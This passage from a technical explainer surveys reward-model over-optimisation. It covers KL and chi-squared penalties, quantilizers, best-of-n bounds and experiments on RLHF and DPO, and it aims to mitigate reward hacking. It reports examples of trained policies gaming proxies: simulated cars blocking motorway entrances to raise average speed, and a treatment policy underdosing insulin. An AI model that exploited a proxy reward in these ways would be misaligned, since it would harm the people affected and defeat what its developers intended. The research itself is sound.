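| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 1.0% |
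| 0.01 | over 99.9% | 10% |

However, the same penalty weight can produce different optimisation strengths under the two penalties. Every output except the overrated one has the same score, so either penalty can only move probability between that output and the rest. A developer who tuned each $\beta$ to reach the same proxy reward would therefore get the same policy from both.

The difference matters once some outputs are good. Suppose 10% of the reference policy's outputs are good, with a true and proxy reward of 1. One in 10,000 is faulty, with a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of 10. The rest have a true and proxy reward of 0. The reference policy's average true reward is then 0.10.

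| Penalty weight $\beta$ | True reward, KL penalty | True reward, chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| 0.001 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

The best KL penalty here, with a weight of about 1.45, reaches only 0.17. A weaker KL penalty that multiplied a good output's odds against an ordinary one by 9 would multiply the faulty output's odds by $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion. The chi-squared penalty can strongly favour the good outputs before the faulty one dominates, but it also fails if the developer makes it weak enough. Its advantage depends on the size of the mistake. If the faulty output scored 1.1 instead of 10, a well-tuned KL penalty would also exceed 0.99.

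KL divergence limits the damage when the scorer's errors are bounded. Wahi shows that if the errors span a range of width $M$, moving away from the reference policy can increase the average overestimate by at most $M\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. Suppose a scorer is exact except that it overrates one of the reference policy's outputs in 10,000 by 1 point, and a new policy produces that output 1% of the time. The new policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.036 nats, so the bound on the increase is 0.13, while the actual increase is 0.0099.

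The corresponding chi-squared bound is $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ times the standard deviation of the scorer's error under the reference policy. This gives 0.0099, which is exactly right. The bound is tighter because it accounts for how rarely the scorer is wrong about ordinary outputs.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply this reasoning to training on a fixed set of human comparisons. They find that algorithms that use the data better can reduce over-optimisation, so missing information in the data is not its only cause. With a chi-squared penalty, the amount of data required depends on how well the data cover the policy the developer hopes to match, whereas without enough pessimism it can depend on the worst-covered policy the model could represent. Their method changes one line of direct preference optimisation, a common way to train on comparisons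 without a separate reward model. The guarantee assumes the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, and they prove that no method can achieve it for preferences in general.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits amplification directly. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it for agents whose stated goal leaves out things their operators care about. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash.

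A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's outputs by proxy reward, keeps the highest-ranked outputs whose probabilities sum to $q$, and samples from them in proportion to their original probabilities. Each remaining output becomes $1/q$ times as probable as before. If one in a million of the reference policy's outputs is disastrous, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ produces disastrous outputs at most once in 10,000 draws on average, however high their proxy reward.

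This guarantee requires no knowledge of the proxy's errors, but the reference policy must seldom produce the harmful outputs. A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ offers no useful protection against a harmful output that the reference policy produces 1% of the time.

In the example with good and faulty outputs, a quantilizer that keeps the top 10.01% earns 0.999, because that fraction contains all the good outputs and very little else. Keeping the top 0.1% earns 0.90, and keeping the top 0.01% leaves only the faulty output. Since quantilizers use only the ranking, these results would be the same if the faulty output scored 1.1.

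Best-of-n sampling also relies on ranking, and it can multiply an output's probability by at most $n$. It scores 0.99 with 64 samples but 0.37 with 10,000, because each extra sample raises that limit. A developer using a quantilizer can draw more samples without changing $q$.

### The cost of more samples

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove how this rising cap affects best-of-n sampling. They compare its true reward with that of a better policy, $\pi^\star$, that the developer would like to match. For rewards between 0 and 1, with constants and logarithms dropped, the shortfall is at most about

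$$\frac{C}{n}+\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}.$$

The *coverage* $C$ is the average of $\pi^\star(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ over outputs drawn from $\pi^\star$. If the better policy always gives the same answer, and the reference policy gives that answer a quarter of the time, $C$ is 4. A larger $C$ means the reference policy produces the desired outputs less often. The scorer's error $\varepsilon$ is the root-mean-square difference between proxy and true reward on the reference policy's outputs.

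With $C=4$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound first falls and then rises:

| Draws $n$ | Too few good candidates, $C/n$ | Scorer error, $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 86 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.0004 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The largest possible shortfall is 1.0, so at 10,000 draws the bound no longer guarantees anything. Huang and colleagues also construct problems in which the loss grows as $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$, showing that performance can get worse, which an upper bound alone does not prove.

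Quite different scorers can have the same $\varepsilon$. A scorer that overrates one output in 10,000 by 1 point has an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, and so does one that overrates one output in 100 by 0.1 points. With 86 draws, best-of-n sampling has less than a 1% chance of drawing an output that the first scorer overrates and a 58% chance of drawing one that the second overrates. With 10,000 draws, the chance for the first scorer rises to 63%. The bound has to cover the worst arrangement of errors at each $n$, so it is often pessimistic for a particular scorer.

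Even with the best choice of $n$, the guarantee improves slowly as the scorer gets better. Reducing $\varepsilon$ a thousandfold shrinks the bound on the shortfall about a hundredfold. The best possible method using the same information would shrink it a thousandfold, because the unavoidable loss is proportional to $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$.

Tasks whose answers are either right or wrong are an exception. A policy that chooses among the correct answers in the same proportions as the reference policy raises the probability of each by the same factor. The first term of the bound then falls as $e^{-n/C}$. In the example, 18 draws bring the total down to about 0.05. Well-tuned best-of-n sampling is close to optimal on such tasks.

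### Pessimistic selection

Huang and colleagues also propose a selection rule, InferenceTimePessimism, that draws outputs approximately as the chi-squared policy would, without training a model. For one prompt it works as follows:

1. Draw $n$ outputs from the reference policy and score them.
2. Sort the scores and find the cut-off $\tau$ at which the average of $\max(0,(\hat R-\tau)/\beta)$ over the sample is 1. This quantity is each output's weight.
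3. Divide each weight by the largest weight any output could have, $(R_{\max}-\tau)/\beta$, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible score. The result is the output's chance of acceptance.
4. Go through a batch of outputs in turn, accepting or rejecting each at random with these chances, and return the first one accepted.
5. If the whole batch fails, return one more draw from the reference policy.

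Suppose four outputs score 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the maximum score is 1, and $\beta=0.2$. The cut-off is 0.3 and the weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3. The rule therefore accepts the third output with probability 29% and the fourth with 86%, whereas best-of-n sampling would always return the fourth.

Drawing more samples gives a better estimate of $\tau$ and makes it more likely that the rule accepts an output. It does not raise the cap on amplification, which is roughly $R_{\max}/\beta$ whatever the value of $n$. Once $n$ is large enough, the shortfall is at most about

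$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}+\beta C+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta},$$

with constants dropped. In the running example, $\beta=0.005$ makes each term 0.02, for a total of 0.06. That figure still applies at 10,000 draws, where the bound for best-of-n sampling has reached 1.0.

If performance starts out better than the guaranteed level, it can still get worse as $n$ grows, but it cannot fall below that level. The developer also has to choose the penalty weight $\beta$ well. At $\beta=0.0001$, the last term alone is 1.0, so a poor choice can do as much damage as too many samples. The ideal $\beta$ depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which developers seldom know. They could tune $\beta$ on examples with known true rewards, as Khalaf and colleagues tune $n$ with HedgeTune.

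The same procedure would be impractical with a KL penalty. With scores between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.05$, the chi-squared rule needs at least a few dozen samples, while imitating the KL policy could require about $e^{20}$ (485 million).

Huang and colleagues tested their rule on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, and harder mathematics problems from MATH. They generated about 20,000 answers to each question and repeatedly sampled from them. The table shows results with Mistral-7B as the reference policy and two of their four reward models, the weakest (OASST) and the largest (ARMO-RM). Both rules could use up to 8,192 answers, and each figure is the percentage change in accuracy relative to the reference policy.

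| Task | Reward model | Pessimistic selection | Best-of-n sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | OASST | +4% | −12% |
| GSM8K | ARMO-RM | +53% | +64% |
| MATH | OASST | +10% | −20% |
| MATH | ARMO-RM | +91% | +102% |

The researchers report results for 11 combinations of task and reference policy with each reward model. With OASST, pessimistic selection had a higher average than best-of-n sampling in ten combinations and tied in the other. With ARMO-RM, best-of-n sampling had the higher average in seven. Many of the gaps are smaller than the standard errors, but the large losses with OASST on Mistral's answers exceed them.

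Results on one GSM8K problem suggest why best-of-n sampling did well with ARMO-RM. The reward model scored its top correct answer above every incorrect one, so drawing more samples helped, and selecting more cautiously only meant missing good answers.

The comparison also favours pessimistic selection because the researchers reported the best value of $\beta$ for each combination but kept $n$ at 8,192 for best-of-n sampling. When they tuned $n$ as well, the two rules performed similarly, as the theory predicts for tasks with right and wrong answers. These tests show that pessimistic selection avoids collapse at large $n$, but not that it reaches a higher peak.

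Other rules limit the harm from drawing many samples. The rule in *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) discards answers that appear rarely in the sample, then chooses the highest-scoring of those left. Its guarantee provably does not worsen as $n$ grows, provided the proxy scores the best answer accurately. Majority voting alone can fail with any number of samples, even with a perfect scorer, because the most common answer may be wrong. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) find that soft best-of-n sampling reduces over-optimisation, especially when the proxy is poor.

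### Average reward and win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026) dispute the earlier paper's conclusion that best-of-n sampling is theoretically inferior in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. Block is also an author of the earlier paper. They measure *win rate* instead of average true reward. Win rate is the probability that a method's output beats a random output from the reference policy, with ties counting as half.

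Sriraman and Block also measure the scorer's error with the *pairwise error*, $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$, instead of the squared error. The pairwise error is the average disagreement between proxy and true reward about which of two reference outputs is better. Doubling every proxy score changes the squared error, even though best-of-n sampling still selects the same output. Reward models learn from comparisons between two outputs, and developers of chat assistants often evaluate models the same way.

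Under these definitions, well-tuned best-of-n sampling is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Its shortfall in win rate is at most about $n\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$ plus a term for good outputs that are unlikely to appear in $n$ draws. The first term grows with $n$, so strong optimisation remains risky.

To remove that danger, Sriraman and Block draw $n$ outputs, keep the top $n/M$ and return one of them at random. With many draws, this is a quantilizer with $q=1/M$. Its shortfall is at most about $M\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}+1/n$, plus a term for any part of the better policy that would require raising an output's probability more than $M$-fold.

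Suppose the pairwise error is 0.001 and no output is more than four times as likely under the better policy as under the reference policy. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the bound for best-of-n sampling is about 0.1 at 100 draws and gives no guarantee at 1,000. With $M=4$, the quantile rule's bound is 0.014 at 100 draws and about 0.004 at 10,000.

The chi-squared rule can do much worse by this measure. For any factor $C$, Sriraman and Block construct a case in which the rule's shortfall in win rate, even with the best $\beta$, is at least $C$ times that of the best quantile rule. The two papers define success and scorer error differently, so their results do not contradict each other.

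Average reward is useful only if the size of a gain or loss is meaningful and the scorer measures it accurately. Win rate uses only the ordering of answers, so a disastrous answer counts the same as a slightly disappointing one. Suppose method A is 1 point better than the reference policy 95% of the time and 100 points worse the other 5%, while method B is 1 point better 80% of the time and otherwise equal. Counting ties as half a win, A has the higher win rate, 95% to 90%, but it loses 4.05 points on average while B gains 0.8. Sriraman and Block prove that a small pairwise error cannot guarantee a good average reward. Win rate suits comparisons of writing style, but it can hide the rare, severe failures that a control method is supposed to prevent.

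### Where to measure drift

The selection rules above choose one complete output. When an agent acts over many steps, a penalty can apply either to its individual choices or to the situations those choices lead to. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that it should apply to the situations.

They start from the idea that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward during ordinary behaviour. Let $\rho$, which must be positive, be the correlation between proxy and true reward over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. They count a policy as reward hacking only if optimising such a proxy leaves it with a lower true reward than the reference policy, a narrower definition than the usual one. If each reward is measured in its own standard deviations under the reference policy, they prove that

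$$\text{gain in true reward}\;\geq\;\frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\text{gain in proxy reward}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

The divergence here compares the two policies' occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy takes each action in each state. The result suggests subtracting $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the proxy reward with a weight proportional to $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, so the penalty should be stronger when the proxy is less reliable. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this framework.

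The guarantee weakens quickly as optimisation gets stronger. Suppose $\rho=0.8$, the proxy scores are normally distributed, and a quantilizer chooses a single output. Keeping the top quarter raises the proxy reward by 1.27 standard deviations and guarantees a true gain of at least 0.29. Keeping the top tenth raises the proxy reward by 1.75 but guarantees no true gain. The true reward may still rise, but the correlation measured on ordinary outputs no longer guarantees it.

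Small changes in an agent's choices can add up to large changes in outcomes. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, and one of the actions available at each step causes permanent harm. Raising that action's probability from 0.1% to 1% adds only 0.014 nats of KL divergence per step, but it raises the chance of harm during the task from 10% to 63%. Quantilizers have the same weakness. Applying one with $q=0.1$ separately at each of ten steps could make a particular sequence of actions up to ten billion times as probable.

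Laidlaw and colleagues found this effect in a simulation of diabetes treatment, where the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's choices but moved patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The researchers prove that penalties on individual choices cannot, in general, guarantee any improvement in true reward.

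They tested penalties in this simulation, three other simulated environments and a chat task in which a large reward model supplied the gold reward. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with each method at its best penalty weight. Higher values are better, which in the first two columns means closer to zero.

| Training method | Traffic control (thousands) | Glucose control (thousands) | Chat |
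|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on choices | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on choices | −1.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL penalty on occupancy | −1.25 | −48.9 | same as on choices |
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −47.6 | same as on choices |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | not tested |

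In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average vehicle speed. Without a penalty, the trained cars blocked the motorway's entrances, which kept the traffic already on it moving fast while everyone else waited.

In glucose control, what the penalty is applied to matters far more than which divergence it uses. Applying the KL penalty to occupancy instead of choices raises the true reward by 24,500, and then switching from KL to chi-squared adds another 1,300. In chat, each episode is a single answer, so penalising occupancy is the same as penalising choices. The chi-squared penalty beats the KL penalty there by 0.13, which is less than the KL penalty's standard deviation of 0.27 across runs.

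These figures also come from the best penalty weight for each method, judged by the true reward, so they measure how well each method can do when tuned and give little information about what happens when a developer optimises too hard. Laidlaw and colleagues report that chi-squared and occupancy penalties also worked over a wider range of weights, which matters more to a developer who cannot measure the true reward. Occupancy penalties are harder to apply, however, because the researchers could not calculate the divergence exactly and had to train a second network to estimate it.

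### Rare errors and common errors

All these guarantees depend on the scorer being fairly accurate on ordinary outputs. In Wahi's five-output example, the rare-error proxy meets that condition, but the common-error proxy does not, because it gives its highest score to a worthless output that the reference policy produces half the time.

Wahi calculates that under the rare-error proxy, the true reward with a KL penalty rises from 0.31 to about 0.67, then falls to 0.40 as the penalty weight drops to 0.05. The table also shows results for a chi-squared penalty and a quantilizer applied to the same outputs. The last row gives the earlier results for the method of limited reach.

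| Method | True reward, rare-error proxy | True reward, common-error proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| KL penalty, $\beta=0.05$ | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Chi-squared penalty, $\beta=0.05$ | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, top 20% | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Limited reach, full budget | 0.60 | 0.04 |

Of the four methods, the quantilizer does best under the rare-error proxy and the KL penalty does worst. Under the common-error proxy, the quantilizer does worst because the overrated output fills its entire top 20%, and all four methods do worse than the unchanged reference policy. The method of limited reach also beats the KL penalty under the rare-error proxy but loses to it under the common-error proxy.

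A simple check of ordinary outputs would distinguish the two proxies. Under the reference policy, the rare-error proxy has a correlation of 0.93 with the true reward. The common-error proxy has a correlation of −0.43, so the theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues does not apply to it. A developer could discover the common error by grading a few dozen outputs, but would probably miss the rare-error proxy's most overrated output, which appears once in 200 draws.

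## Experiments comparing best-of-n sampling with reinforcement learning

Finding an error that appears once in 200 draws is expensive with human graders, and plotting true reward against optimisation strength takes many grades at every strength. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by using a large reward model for all the grading. Their 2022 models are small by today's standards, but later researchers have reused the design many times.

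### The gold-reward design

The experiment had four steps:

1. Gao and colleagues took GPT-3 models that OpenAI had fine-tuned on human demonstrations of following instructions. In most runs the starting policy had 1.2 billion parameters.
2. The policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts. The gold reward, a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, scored both answers, and the higher score always won. This produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons.
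3. The researchers kept 10% of the comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models on the rest. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimised against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and graded the results with the gold reward.

The experiments used PPO without a KL penalty, except in one set of runs that tested the penalty. Scores were rescaled so that the starting policy averaged zero and the gold reward had a variance of one. A gold reward of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

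One of the paper's examples shows that the gold reward is fallible. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy picked "A sponge" from 10 draws, which had a gold reward of 0.48. From 100 draws it picked an answer about a tornado, which had a gold reward of −0.34. From 30,000 draws it picked an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. Gold rewards for single prompts are this erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

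### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Two simple formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

In both formulas, the constant $\alpha$ governs the gain and the constant $\beta$ governs how quickly the damage builds up. Their values differ between the two methods and can depend on the proxy.

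Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling, the slope is $\alpha-2\beta d$, so the peak is at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and its height is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. A caption in the paper mistakenly gives the distance $\alpha/2\beta$ as the peak reward. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha-\beta-\beta\log d$, so the peak is at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and its height is $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$.

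Dividing each curve by its own peak distance and peak height removes the constants and leaves only the shapes:

| Distance, as a multiple of the peak distance | Best-of-n, share of peak reward | Reinforcement learning, share of peak reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 0% | 61% |
| 2.72 | −195% | 0% |

Best-of-n sampling loses all its gain at twice the peak distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. Reinforcement learning loses all its gain at 2.72 times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. Overshooting the peak by a given proportion therefore loses a smaller share of the gain with reinforcement learning. Both formulas predict unlimited losses if optimisation continues. The reinforcement learning formula also has an infinite slope at $d=0$, and the researchers say it probably fails close to the starting policy.

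"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" chose its best-of-n formula using results from up to 1,000 draws, about 6 nats, and then tested it in a new experiment with up to 60,000 draws, about 10 nats. Curves fitted to the lower range accurately predicted the new results.

This was a demanding test. If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, for example, the gold reward peaks at 1.00 with about 147 draws and is still 0.95 with 1,000, so up to that point a curve that levelled off would look much the same. With 60,000 draws, the formula gives 0.66. The reinforcement learning formula also extrapolated well, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers chose that formula after trying several alternatives on their data.

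### What a larger proxy changes

Larger proxies led to higher gold rewards. In the reinforcement learning runs, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted proxies of every size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. At $d=1$, which is one nat, $\log d$ is zero, so the formula gives a gold reward of $\alpha$ for any $\beta$. If the formula holds that early, a run stopped at one nat would show no benefit from a larger proxy.

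The benefit of a larger proxy appears later in optimisation and can be substantial. With $\alpha=1$, a small proxy with $\beta=1/2$ and a larger one with $\beta=1/3$ both give a gold reward of 1 at $d=1$. At $d=7.4$, a KL divergence of about 55 nats, the run with the small proxy has lost its entire gain, while the run with the larger proxy is at its peak of 2.46.

The size of the policy mattered less, though Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes. The policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. They had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy sooner, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same.

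### A change of rank

Best-of-n sampling and PPO use very different amounts of KL divergence. With best-of-n sampling, KL divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of $n$, because every answer still comes from the starting policy. Each PPO step starts from the policy that the previous step produced, and without a penalty the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach its peak and to do serious damage. Lambert considers comparing the two methods valid in some contexts, since researchers can calculate KL divergence for both, but Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to equate the optimisation strength of different methods.

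They therefore also compared the methods at equal proxy reward, where the curves looked much more alike. At first, best-of-n sampling gave more gold reward for the same proxy reward. With further optimisation the order reversed, and reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold reward.

The experiment measured a crossover between the two methods when they optimised the same kind of proxy. A developer comparing them at a modest proxy reward would choose best-of-n sampling, but one who could stop each method at its peak would choose reinforcement learning. The experiment did not establish why. One plausible reason is that reinforcement learning can make good answers common even when the starting policy would almost never write them, whereas best-of-n sampling can only select from answers that policy produces. The result comes from one set of prompts and mostly default PPO settings, so the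 crossover may occur at a different point in other systems.

### Ranking answers and separating them

Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of a proxy's scores, while reinforcement learning is also affected by how far apart they are. In reinforcement learning, an answer's probability rises faster the further its score is above average. If a proxy scores a good answer 0.51 and a bad one 0.50, best-of-n sampling picks the good one every time, but the small difference gives reinforcement learning only a weak training signal.

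Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that reinforcement learning is slow when a proxy gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to write, even if it ranks them perfectly. Their lower bound on training time is proportional to the variance of the proxy's scores raised to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold cut in variance makes the bound ten times as large. By contrast, a proxy that ranks answers perfectly is always optimal for best-of-n sampling.

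Razin and colleagues tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter language model against several rewards, all put on the same scale. A strong public reward model served as the gold reward. They also made a compressed copy of it, which kept its ranking but moved the scores closer together. For each reward, the table gives the variance of its scores over the starting policy's answers and the share of pairs of those answers it ranked correctly.

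| Reward used for training | Variance | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained on the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66% |
| Proxy trained on other models' answers | 0.314 | 59% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the compressed gold reward raised the gold score much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on a proxy raised the gold score more than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell.

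After one epoch, the increase in gold score correlated at 0.83 with a reward's variance and at −0.28 with its accuracy on the policy's own answers. These correlations cover only six reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate but slow to learn from, so the negative correlation means little. The experiment does show that a proxy can outperform others in a short reinforcement learning run because the policy learns from it quickly, before its inaccuracy matters.

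### The KL penalty and early stopping

In a separate set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. A heavier penalty made the policy settle closer to the starting model. But at a given KL divergence, penalised and unpenalised runs had the same gold reward, so the penalty worked like early stopping.

At the same KL divergence, penalised runs achieved a higher proxy reward than unpenalised runs but the same gold reward, so the proxy overstated their quality by more. A developer who watched only the proxy would have thought the penalty improved the policies.

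In an online discussion of the paper, a reader pointed out that the two kinds of run must therefore produce different policies that happen to receive the same gold reward. Gao, posting as leogao, guessed that the cause was the extra training steps penalised runs take to reach the same drift. He was less confident in the penalty result than in the paper's other findings. The result had also appeared in other environments, but some evidence suggested that it did not hold with other hyperparameters (the settings of the training algorithm).

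The runs without a KL penalty were still partly restrained, because PPO discourages each update from moving far from a recent version of the policy. This slows drift from the starting model. Comparing these runs with the penalised ones therefore does not show how a KL penalty would perform in an algorithm without PPO's limit.

### Retraining the proxy between rounds

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to predict the benefit of training a new proxy on fresh comparisons as the policy changes. Suppose a policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, and each new proxy has the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Each round then contributes $\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)$, and the total is

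$$d(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta d\log k.$$

The second term is the gain from retraining. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, a single round reaches its peak of 1.36 at a distance of 2.72. Covering the same distance in two rounds would give 2.30.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, later ran repeated rounds of RLHF with PPO. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxy reward models 70 million or 160 million, and the gold reward model 7 billion. With a single round, the gold reward collapsed and became negative once the policy had drifted beyond about 200 nats. When they restarted the policy from the original model in each round, the gold reward after four rounds stayed positive even at high drift. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

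The details of retraining mattered mainly under strong optimisation. Different ways of combining the proxies from successive rounds gave similar results up to a KL divergence of about 50 nats. Training each new proxy on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked better than training it on only the latest ones, especially between 50 and 200 nats. This approach gave the later proxies more data, which probably explains much of its advantage. Best-of-n sampling would need about $10^{22}$ draws to reach 50 nats, so no practical best-of-n experiment could have shown these differences.

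Restarting the policy from the original model in each round was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, the average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Gao's formula assumes that distances add up from round to round and that each new proxy works equally well, but in these runs a policy that had already over-optimised did not recover, even with a new proxy.

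### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) still found over-optimisation in DPO and in two related methods, IPO (identity preference optimisation) and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration).

All three methods start from a margin, which measures how much more the policy has come to favour the preferred answer $y_w$ over the rejected answer $y_l$:

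$$m=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the weight of the implied KL penalty, so a smaller $\beta$ permits more drift. The methods differ in the loss they assign to each margin:

| Margin $m$ | DPO loss, $-\log\sigma(m)$ | IPO loss, $(m-1)^2$ | SLiC loss, $\max(0,1-m)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 1 | 1 |
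| 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 4 | 0 |

DPO always rewards a larger margin, SLiC is indifferent beyond 1, and IPO pushes the margin back towards 1.

Rafailov and colleagues trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of $\beta$ for each of three methods. They measured quality by win rate, the share of posts for which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset, instead of a gold reward. As the KL budget grew, the win rate rose and then fell under all three methods. With large budgets, the summaries were often best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data and got worse with further training.

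IPO over-optimised least and drifted less from the reference model at the same $\beta$, as its loss would suggest. DPO and SLiC performed alike. The smallest models deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest IPO model showed little or no decline. The differences between methods therefore depended on both the KL budget and model size, and a test with a narrow budget would have missed most of them.

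Each setting had only one training run, and the win rates came from 256 posts, which gives a standard error of about three percentage points near 50%, so the broad rise and fall is more convincing than any small difference between methods. The experiment did not include PPO, so it does not show how direct methods compare with reinforcement learning. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$, the shape he found for best-of-n sampling, fitted about equally well.

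Over-optimisation in DPO may have a different cause than in ordinary reinforcement learning. The DPO loss compares only answers in the dataset and ignores how much probability the policy gives to everything else. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. A policy that gives those two answers equal probability has the lowest possible loss, even if it puts nearly all its probability on the third, which nobody has rated. In a small simulation with one comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data.

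Training statistics were poor predictors of the decline. For DPO and SLiC, a model's accuracy at ranking pairs of answers by its implied rewards was almost unrelated to its win rate. For IPO the two were weakly related, but only because larger models did better on both measures.

### How much drift the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that training on more comparisons produced better proxies. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than guessing. Training for four passes over the same comparisons was no better than training for one, but a single pass over four times as many comparisons brought a clear gain. Gao and colleagues did not find a clean formula for how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the number of comparisons.

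Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, published in September 2026. In their model, each possible response has a true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each is suitable for a given prompt with probability $p$. A developer has $M$ comparisons and lets the policy drift up to $K$ nats from a reference policy that ignores the rewards. The average gain in true reward is then at most

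$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The first limit comes from drift. The proof bounds the gain by $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$. This bound is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The limit is linear in $d$, like the early part of Gao's best-of-n curve.

The second limit comes from the data. $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ suit a particular prompt. The developer knows nothing about responses that were never compared, so choosing one of them brings no gain on average. Even with exact knowledge of every compared response, the developer can do no better than pick the best of about $2pM$ draws from a normal distribution, which gives an average gain of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

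The two limits are equal when $K=\log(1+2pM)$. The table lists this $K$ for $p=0.01$, an illustrative value, and the number of best-of-n draws that produces that much drift.

| Comparisons $M$ | Drift where the limits meet | Largest possible gain | Best-of-n draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.6 nats | 2.3σ | 34 |
| 30,000 | 6.4 nats | 3.6σ | 1,630 |
| 300,000 | 8.7 nats | 4.2σ | 16,300 |

The useful number of draws grows almost in proportion to the number of comparisons, but the largest possible gain grows very slowly. It less than doubles with 500 times as many comparisons.

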